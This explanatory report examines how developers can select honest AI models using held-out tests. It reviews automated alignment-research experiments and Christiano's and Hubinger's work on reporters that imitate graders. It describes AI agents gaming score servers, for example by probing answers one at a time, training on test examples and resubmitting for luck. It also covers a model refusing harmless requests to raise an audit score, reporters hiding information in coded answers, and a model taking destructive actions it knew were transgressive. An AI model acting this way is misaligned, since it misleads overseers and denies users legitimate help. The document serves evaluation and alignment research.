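Reusing a test often does less harm than theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews earlier evidence of this: in image recognition, improvements on heavily reused tests mostly carried over to new ones, and more than a hundred machine-learning competitions showed little serious overfitting. One explanation the paper discusses is that competing models tend to make similar predictions, which limits how far any of them can fit the quirks of a test.

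They then had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred attempts at each. The agents saw a score after each attempt, and the researchers measured every improvement on separate data. The two scores stayed close on all eight tasks. The researchers attribute this to good training methods being simple to describe. When a new agent was given a summary of at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text) and no access to the test, it matched the original agent to within 5 per cent at 38 of 41 improvements.

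The result changed when the researchers gave agents the test examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the test score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on separate data. Many of the agents had trained on the test examples.

*AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments with agents that enter machine-learning competitions. Choosing each agent's final entry by its true test score, instead of the score the agent had been optimising, would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap both to gaming and to using the same examples for the search and the final choice.

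Developers should be cautious about applying Bertran and colleagues' reassuring main result to honesty tests. Their tests contained at least 5,000 examples each, while a test that needs bilingual speakers or other experts may have a few hundred. An honesty test is also meant to catch candidates that have learned to please whoever grades them, and a test's quirks can raise these candidates' scores more than an ordinary image classifier's.

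### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Research on weak-to-strong training offers a closer comparison. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their models belonged to the GPT-4 family and are now obsolete, but the set-up is still in use:

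1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tune a large model on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see what it could do with perfect supervision.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which has the same form as the score for probes in the quirky models:

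PGR = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct answers − small model).

If the small model scores 60 per cent, and the large model scores 80 per cent when trained on correct answers and 72 per cent when trained on the small model's labels, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers.

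GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when it learned from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. The models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

The large models also came to copy their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that a large model often agreed with its teacher noticeably more often than the teacher was right. If a teacher is right on 70 per cent of questions and its student agrees with it on 85 per cent, the student must repeat the teacher's mistakes on at least 15 per cent of all questions. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training examples. The student seems to have learned the task first and its teacher's errors afterwards.

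Stopping training when accuracy measured against the correct answers peaked raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points for preferences and 15 for language tasks, compared with training to the end. On the language tasks, it was also about 10 points better than stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaked. But finding the peak requires correct answers, which developers wouldn't have if the weak labels were the best available. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and say it isn't a valid method. They also note that their best accuracies may be slightly too high because the measurements were noisy. Noise inflates the score of the luckiest of 20 candidates in the same way.

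Developers who have trusted answers about tone are in a better position than Burns and colleagues assumed, because they can choose the saved copy of the model that does best on tone. They then need other questions to measure how good that copy is. They also can't tell whether the best stopping point for tone is the best one for questions that nobody can answer.

Larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues warn that imitation may be a greater danger with human labellers. A large model is trained on a great deal of text about people, but little of its training text would teach it how a small model errs.

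The researchers also had a reuse problem, because they checked their methods against correct answers many times during development. To limit it, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

### Nine agents with unlimited attempts

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. The experiment used two small open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to say which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two other tasks were to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct and whether a piece of code was correct.

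Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it. Each had its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start, and they shared findings and code. After five days, or 800 combined hours of work, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

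The agents never received the correct answers to the test, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back the PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore the highest score from a long search guided by the same test, and it may be inflated.

To test whether the agents' methods worked beyond the chat task, the researchers applied two of them to mathematics and code, allowing changes only to the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code. So the agents' methods did work on other tasks, but less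 generally than the chat score suggested.

The researchers adapted one of the methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, but it improved a measure of helpfulness by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes a different one, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The researchers suspect they drew out the model's preferences too crudely, since they tried only one simple way of asking. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the models and data used to develop them.

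The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The table compares these with what might happen in a test of honesty about French.

| What agents did | A similar problem in a tone test |
|---|---|
| Noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right | The trusted answer is nearly always the more negative reading |
| Grouped code by the AI model that wrote it, and learned which groups were usually correct | Ironic letters all come from one novelist with a recognisable style |
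| Ran the code to see whether it worked | A candidate finds the letter online with a commentary |
| Trained with many random seeds, kept the best scorer, and used it to train the next generation | Developers build each new candidate from the last winner |
| Changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose | Developers resubmit a candidate with small changes until they know the graders' answers |

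Changing one answer at a time works because an exact score shows whether the change was right. On a yes-or-no test of 200 questions, each answer is worth half a percentage point, so 200 submissions would be enough to learn every answer. The agents did this only for the five questions they were least sure of.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries. But none of the researchers had predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks again.

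New questions from a different source didn't always expose the tricks either. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on questions the researchers had deliberately made different, such as harder programming problems. Developers who hold back a second set of tone questions could also miss such tricks if the same people chose the letters and wrote the answers for both sets.

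### Ten alignment failures and a separate audit

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner divided the tests more carefully. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery of the user, and hiding uncertainty. Teams of five agents worked on one behaviour at a time for up to 48 hours. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training a small open model on one GPU, and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

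For deception, the tests had these roles:

| Role | Test | What the agents knew |
|---|---|---|
| Score to improve | Three parts of MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure | Its name and their scores, but no examples |
| Choosing among the leading methods | DeceptionBench, which gives models other reasons to deceive | Only that some hidden test existed |
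| Final check | Petri, in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and another AI judge scores the conversation | Nothing was chosen by this score |

The score for each test was the share of the distance to a perfect result that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 57 per cent but the geometric mean is 40 per cent. The geometric mean falls to zero if the method brings no improvement on even one of the tests. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

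The best method for reducing deception closed 82 per cent of the gap. Anthropic gives an average of 85 per cent over several runs, so this wasn't one lucky run, though each figure is still the best of many attempts. Across the ten failures, the best methods closed between 26 per cent (for flattery) and 96 per cent (for exploiting flaws in a task's reward). Experienced researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat theirs every time. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 noisy results.

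The gains mostly held outside the search. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models with up to 4.7 times as many parameters (4.5 times for deception). In the Petri audits, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

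The audits also show where further search stopped helping. For deception, the researchers audited four methods at different ranks on the leaderboard, using 100 conversations for each. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is better.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Petri score for deception |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 |
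| Near the middle | 5.4 |
| Winner | 5.7 |

The winner was no more honest in the audit than a method from the middle of the leaderboard, despite closing much more of the gap on the tests that the agents were optimising. Most of the improvement on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, also came by the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know why. The methods may already have gained all they could from the tests, or small models trained for 30 minutes may have reached their limit. The gains may also have been steady but too small to detect with four methods. Whatever the reason, a developer choosing between the middle and top methods would have learned little about deception from their leaderboard scores.

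Optimising for a single test was riskier. One team working on prompt injection used only one test and closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on it. On three tests the team hadn't seen, the same method widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on one, and closed it by 2.0 per cent on another and 69.4 per cent on the third. A developer whose only held-out test was the third would have concluded that the method generalised well. Three other teams each optimised for a single test of resistance to harmful requests, and on average their winning methods barely improved results on tests the teams hadn't seen.

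The monitors caught less cheating than in April, so the agents may have cheated less. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported method.

Another experiment applied the approach to a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the agent was optimising the Petri score, so this result is weaker evidence than the audits of the small models, where nobody had used Petri to choose anything.

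Optimising for an audit score can also reward needless refusals. When agents optimised Petri scores for a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest scorer achieved its result partly by refusing harmless requests, and the researchers rejected it. An honesty test has the same weakness, because a candidate can avoid giving dishonest answers by declining every difficult question. Developers should count refusals separately and compare them with how often the candidate declines questions it can clearly answer.

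### Protecting the questions

The simplest protection is a new set of questions for each attempt, but it is expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the number of questions needed for T attempts as

T × ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the largest acceptable error in any score and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For 20 attempts, an error of at most 5 points and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this comes to about 26,700 questions. If the developers had fixed all 20 candidates in advance, they could have used the same 1,340 or so questions for every one. (These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors are much smaller.)

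Developers can avoid most of that problem by seeing less information about test results. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a competition leaderboard that limits what entrants can learn from repeated submissions. Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which an agent learns only whether its latest model beat its previous best. On all eight tasks, these agents did as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 test examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the researchers could guarantee that the first accepted model's score was within 2.4 points of its true value and the seventh's within 4.7. For a test of 200 questions, the same formula gives margins of about 12 and 23 points, which are too wide to be of much use.

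The limit on improvements matters as well as the limit on detail, because an agent that learns only "better" or "not better" can still change one answer at a time and find out whether it was right.

Selecting by a pass mark requires even less feedback. Dwork and colleagues show that an analyst who receives little information from a test can't fit it closely, even when each step depends on earlier answers. Suppose developers learn only whether each candidate passed, and stop at the first pass. Before the seventh candidate, all they know is that six have failed. Only 20 such histories are possible in 20 attempts, so the guarantee is the same as for 20 candidates fixed in advance, and 1,340 questions are enough. This holds only if nobody who trains the models sees the failed answers. If a grader tells the developers that the last candidate missed the sarcasm in a letter, the next candidate is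 no longer independent of the test.

It therefore helps if the people who train the models are not the people who hold the test questions. Chen and colleagues kept their hidden tests under a separate computer account that the agents couldn't read, and an AI monitor checked each method's code before it ran. It is harder to keep a company's own staff away from the questions, especially when they want to know why an expensive model failed.

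Finally, developers can keep one test for the end and use it once. It should come from different people and cover different kinds of question than the tests used for selection, because a shortcut that works on one test may also work on a similar one. In the French case, developers might use novels and newspapers to choose a candidate, and keep private letters graded by another group of bilingual speakers for the final test. With 400 letters, the typical error at 80 per cent accuracy would be 2 points, and the search would not have inflated the score.

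If the chosen model fails the final test and the developers give the same test to a newly trained model, the test becomes part of the selection. After several rounds, a pass is no longer independent evidence that a model's honesty carries over to questions people cannot check. The developers could keep a second final test in reserve, or agree in advance to change the training method and commission new questions after a failure. Either option costs money just when they have had to reject a finished model, so they would do well to pay for the extra questions before training begins.

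## Models that pass every checkable test without being honest

A fresh final test protects developers from luck and from the effects of their own search, but not from a candidate model that imitates the people who wrote the test's answers.

In the French case, suppose the bilingual speakers who grade the tone questions all learned their French in Paris. A letter from Quebec describes a concert with the words *C'était écœurant !* In standard French this means "It was disgusting," but in Quebec it is often high praise. The bilingual speakers don't know the Quebec usage, and the dictionary doesn't list it.

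| Question | Honest reporter | Imitator of the English readers | Imitator of the bilingual speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does *joli* ordinarily mean? | Pretty | Pretty | Pretty |
| Is someone who says *C'est du joli !* pleased or annoyed? | Annoyed | Pleased | Annoyed |
| Did the writer from Quebec like the concert? | Yes | No | No |

Only the third question, which nobody available can answer, separates the honest reporter from the imitator of the bilingual speakers.

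A careful imitator, meaning a model that gives the answer careful labellers would accept, is still useful. It does the work of a bilingual speaker at lower cost, and developers lose nothing by using it on questions a bilingual speaker would get right. But they wanted an honest model for the questions a bilingual speaker could not answer correctly.

### Three kinds of candidate

Suppose developers train 1,000 candidate models, of which 10 per cent are honest reporters, 60 per cent imitate ordinary labellers and 30 per cent imitate careful labellers. The held-out test is passed by 90 per cent of the honest reporters, 90 per cent of the models that imitate careful labellers and 10 per cent of those that imitate ordinary labellers.

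| Kind of candidate | Trained | Passed | Share before the test | Share after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 100 | 90 | 10% | 21% |
| Ordinary imitator | 600 | 60 | 60% | 14% |
| Careful imitator | 300 | 270 | 30% | 64% |

The test gets rid of most of the ordinary imitators, and an accepted model is about twice as likely to be honest as an untested one. But there were three careful imitators for every honest reporter before the test, and there are still three afterwards. In general,

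ratio of honest to careful after the test = ratio before × (pass rate of honest / pass rate of careful),

and here the two pass rates are equal.

More tests of the same kind hardly help. A second independent test leaves 81 honest reporters, 6 ordinary imitators and 243 careful imitators, so about 25 per cent of the accepted models are honest. Further tests can't raise that share above 25 per cent, even if they remove every ordinary imitator. A developer who believed that all the dishonest candidates were ordinary imitators would calculate a 90 per cent chance of honesty after two tests.

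Assuming equal pass rates also favours the honest reporters. If 20 of a test's 200 trusted answers are wrong, an honest model that knew all the right answers would score 90 per cent, while a perfect imitator of the people who wrote the answers would score 100. A pass mark of 95 per cent would then reject the honest model and accept the imitator. Even with a smaller difference, such as pass rates of 80 per cent for honest reporters and 95 per cent for careful imitators, three tests would leave five careful imitators for every honest reporter, compared with three if the pass rates were equal. Picking the candidate with the highest score would also favour imitators over honest reporters.

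Developers could hire better labellers. A bilingual speaker from Quebec would catch the mistake about the concert, and a model that imitates the Parisian speakers would then fail. But some other candidate might imitate the new group, including its mistakes. Each improvement widens the range of questions on which imitation does no harm, which may be very useful, but developers still won't know what a model does outside that range.

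The Alignment Research Center considered training a model on answers from a series of labellers, each more careful than the last, in the hope that the model would extend the trend to the truth. The model might instead learn to imitate a labeller somewhat more careful than any in the series, who could still miss some kinds of tampering in the vault. Developers could try to prevent this by telling the model which labeller produced each answer, so that imitating any one labeller would not fit all the data. But the simplest rule might then be to predict the answer of whichever labeller the developers name. If they asked for the answer of an impossibly careful labeller, the model would have to predict something that could never have appeared in its data, and the center expects it to behave badly.

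### Why careful labellers might be hard to imitate

Careful imitators may be much rarer than in the example, and Christiano gave a reason to hope so in 2021. To imitate an ordinary labeller, a model has to predict what one person would say, but a careful process might involve many people, recordings from several cameras, and AI systems that help to interpret them. Predicting the result of such a process might take a more complicated rule, because a model can't easily simulate another model as large as itself.

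Christiano's plan used two sets of training questions. A simple labelling process gets everything right on the small set. The large set adds some extra questions to these, perhaps a tenth as many, on which the simple process makes mistakes that a complex process catches. Christiano used the answers to these extra questions for training, whereas someone selecting a model keeps them for the test.

Christiano invented figures of 1,000 bits for imitating ordinary labellers and 10,000 bits for honest reporting, including its full translation into human language. He then added a third figure, 2,000 bits for predicting the complex process. A bit is a single yes-or-no choice, so if training picked rules at random, each extra bit in a rule would halve the chance of getting that rule.

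The extra questions rule out the 1,000-bit rule, but the next shortest is the careful imitator. Honest reporting is 8,000 bits longer, so Christiano needed a way to make it pay for itself. Slightly simplified, his method was this:

1. Give the model two outputs, both drawing on the same knowledge of the world. In the version he hoped for, the first answers honestly and the second predicts the simple process. Together they take 11,000 bits.
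2. Leave blank the part of the model's knowledge that concerns how people answer questions.
3. Fill in the blank, but accept only versions in which the two outputs agree on the small set.

The saving comes from the last step. If the model filled in the blank at random, it would nearly always describe people who use words wrongly, and the second output would disagree with the honest one. Requiring the two outputs to agree rules out those descriptions, so the model doesn't have to specify the correct use of language a second time, which saves 10,000 bits if the specification is that long.

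The table compares some of the possible pairs, leaving out the shared knowledge. Developers would use the first output.

| First output | Second output | Bits for both | Bits saved | Net length | Fits the large set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Honest | Predicts complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Predicts complex process | Predicts complex process | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | Yes |
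| Predicts simple process | Predicts simple process | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | No |

With the two-output model alone, honest reporting only ties with the simple imitator. The extra questions then rule out the simple imitator, and honest reporting beats the careful imitator by 1,000 bits.

Christiano called the assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic". The trusted answers must match honest ones throughout both sets, because even a few mistakes in a large enough set would lead to imitation being chosen over honesty. The small set must contain enough information to determine all 10,000 bits of language. The complex process must also be harder to predict than the simple one, and his biggest worry here was that predicting even the simple process might require the same complicated tricks.

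The last assumption concerns a pair missing from the table, whose first output predicts the complex process and whose second predicts the simple one. The two outputs will usually agree, since careful labellers mostly confirm what ordinary ones say. But if requiring them to agree saved more than about 1,000 bits, this pair would be shorter than the honest one. Christiano thought it would probably save much less, but admitted that this assumption might be dicey.

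He doubted that the details would hold up, and Hubinger, who worked on the idea with him, soon found problems. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* explains that a model could use the agreement step to save bits on something other than language. For example, it might accept only descriptions of the world that predict the second half of each training video from the first half. That could determine most of the model's knowledge, including how people talk, so being honest would save few additional bits.

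Hubinger tried to prevent this by requiring agreement on all possible questions, not just those in the training data. The model then needs an exemption for questions that people can't understand, since people's answers to those will be wrong. But a model could make every question exempt by filling in the blank with people who understand nothing. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it basically fatal to that version. In the comments, Christiano said that other problems were very likely to defeat the whole family of approaches. Hubinger was still optimistic about searching for new kinds of training, because researchers had explored so few.

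The bit counts also suggest that selection depends heavily on the training method. If Christiano's assumptions held, developers could train the two-output model on the small set alone. Honest reporters and ordinary imitators would then be about equally common, careful imitators would be extremely rare, and a held-out test would remove most of the remaining dishonest candidates. Without the saving, there would be 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ careful imitators for every honest reporter, and no amount of retraining would find an honest reporter. Developers can't use these figures to determine which case they are in, because real training doesn't pick rules at random and nobody has measured these lengths for a neural network.

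### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method can't guarantee an honest model if it relies only on behaviour and would accept any model that does perfectly in training. This is true even if every label is correct. They show why with the example of an engineer who labels code as correct or faulty, and their proof differs depending on whether the engineer makes mistakes during training.

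#### The engineer makes mistakes that a model can learn

Suppose the engineer never notices when a program fails under heavy traffic. For such a program, the model might estimate a 95 per cent chance that the code is faulty but only a 5 per cent chance that the engineer will label it faulty. Training rewards the model for matching the engineer's label. By the model's own estimates, the honest answer, "faulty", has a 5 per cent chance of being rewarded, compared with 95 per cent for "correct". Any model that maximises its reward will therefore answer "correct".

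The theorem applies whenever, for some question in training,

most probable label, given what the model observes ≠ most probable truth, given the same observations.

Occasional random slips don't meet this condition, because the truth is then still the best prediction of each label.

The proof assumes that the model does as well as possible in every situation and that its answers don't change the facts they describe. Real training stops well short of perfection, and the theorem doesn't establish how many predictable mistakes it takes before a real model starts to imitate. But it implies that better training on the same labels could make a model less honest.

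#### The engineer makes no mistakes in training

Now suppose that all the training code is simple enough for the engineer to label correctly, but that the model will later have to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The argument has four steps:

1. Define two goals. One gives a point for each true answer, and the other gives a point for each answer that matches what the engineer would say.
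2. On the training code the engineer is always right, so the same answers earn points under both goals.
3. Consider a model that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere. It does perfectly in training, so a method that would accept any such model may produce it.
4. On code with subtle faults, the engineer would say "correct", and so does the model.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which uses what Friedl and colleagues call indifference. A training method is indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. This definition ignores probabilities, so the theorem would still apply to a method that produced an honest model 999 times in 1,000 and an imitator once. Putting an honest model in the third step would likewise show that the method may produce an honest model. The theorem therefore means that developers can't be certain of getting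 an honest model, but it isn't evidence that imitators are common.

The argument also applies to held-out tests. Suppose the developers reject every model that fails on programs a security team spent a week examining. This removes models that imitate the engineer, but the same four steps apply to the security team if there is some fault the team would miss.

The theorem applies only to indifferent methods. As an example of a method that isn't indifferent, Friedl and colleagues describe training a model until it reaches some level of ability, which favours models above that level over those below it. But this wouldn't separate an honest reporter from an equally able imitator. To do that, a method would have to use evidence from inside the model, or favour honest models for some reason other than ability, such as the shorter descriptions Christiano hoped they would have.

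Some of the theorem's other assumptions make honesty easier than it would be in practice. For example, it assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. A real model might represent code in a way that matches no human concept, in which case it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

### Looking at more than the answers

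In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways of training an honest reporter. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000. Many proposals relied on differences in how honest reporters and imitators produce their answers. The center judged each proposal by looking for counterexamples, which are plausible ways the training could still produce an imitator. Most counterexamples rest on the assumption that imitation is simpler and faster than honest reporting.

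One proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the AI's internal state changes very little. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the vault's camera, showing a film of the diamond in its place. Putting up the screen takes a second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. A labeller would notice the first nine attempts but not the tenth, so a reporter that imitates the labeller would say that the diamond was gone nine times and then that it was safe. An honest reporter would describe the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way.

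The counterexample is an AI that stores its knowledge as something like a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters the list but greatly alters what it describes, so the honest reporter's answers would change sharply too, and the penalty might favour the imitator.

Several entrants proposed limiting how many activations the reporter can read. An honest reporter needs the parts of the AI's internal picture that represent the diamond itself, while an imitator needs information about what the camera will show. In one version, developers would train many reporters, each reading a different random set of activations, and hope that some sets contained enough information for honesty but not for imitation. This is close to selection because it produces varied candidates. But if imitation needs far fewer activations than honesty, nearly every set large enough for honest reporting will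 also be large enough for imitation.

Developers could reward reporters for giving answers that help a second AI predict the first AI's activations. Honest answers should help because they contain information about what really happened in the vault. An imitator's answers should be less useful, since it gives the same answer whether the diamond is there or a robber has replaced it with a film.

However, a reporter could pass on the information in code, for example through its choice of words. If developers removed that freedom, it could encode the information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Each answer would look plausible to a person, and the second AI could learn the code.

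The center also considered training many reporters with different random seeds and keeping those that agree with one another. In the example of 1,000 candidates, this would make things worse. The 420 that pass the test include three careful imitators for every honest reporter, and two careful imitators agree with each other just as two honest reporters do. If developers chose pairs at random and kept those that agreed, they would accept about nine pairs of careful imitators for every pair of honest reporters.

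### What evidence from inside a model could add

The center wanted methods that would work however a model turned out, so it rejected any proposal for which it found a single plausible counterexample. Developers who select among finished models can use weaker evidence. Suppose a test of a model's internals passes 80 per cent of honest reporters and 40 per cent of imitators of either kind. Of the 420 candidates, it would leave 72 honest reporters, 24 ordinary imitators and 108 careful ones. An accepted model would have a 35 per cent chance of being honest, up from 21 per cent, and there would be two honest reporters for every three careful imitators, up from one for every three. Tests based on the careful labellers' answers could not improve that ratio, however many there were or however accurate their measurements.

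Developers can look at whether a model's answers depend on a prediction about its graders. In the French case, they might try to find the activations that represent who will grade the answer, and change them to represent someone from Quebec instead of a Parisian. If the model's answer about the concert then changed, the model was probably answering to suit the grader.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that read from a model's activations whether it recognised a test, and others that changed its behaviour by adjusting those activations. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, which developers might not have learned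 from its answers.

But an honest model may also represent its reader, for instance to choose words the reader will understand. Finding such a representation therefore proves little unless changing it also changes the substance of the answers. Even then, an honest model could reasonably change its answer because a new grader might be a clue to where a letter came from.

An imitator could also be hard to recognise from its internal workings. Some entrants for the prize proposed penalising reporters whose workings resemble a prediction of human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center answered that training could produce an imitator whose workings are too scrambled for anyone to see the resemblance. This problem is serious if developers train models to reduce the measured resemblance, but less so if they use the measure only to reject finished models.

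Measuring how often such a test is wrong may be the hardest part. Developers would need models they know to be careful imitators, and to identify those they would need questions that careful labellers get wrong and a more accurate source of answers than those labellers. They could instead build imitators of ordinary labellers, check that the test catches those, and assume that careful imitators work similarly inside. This assumption could easily fail, because truth probes often do poorly on kinds of statement they weren't trained on.

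A model might also answer honestly only when it recognises a test. Li and colleagues found that 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.89, and that the newest model from each of three companies did best. Their study measured the ability to recognise tests, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary separately. Still, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, said that the low rates of misbehaviour of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about its alignment because it recognised tests so often, according to the news site Transformer.
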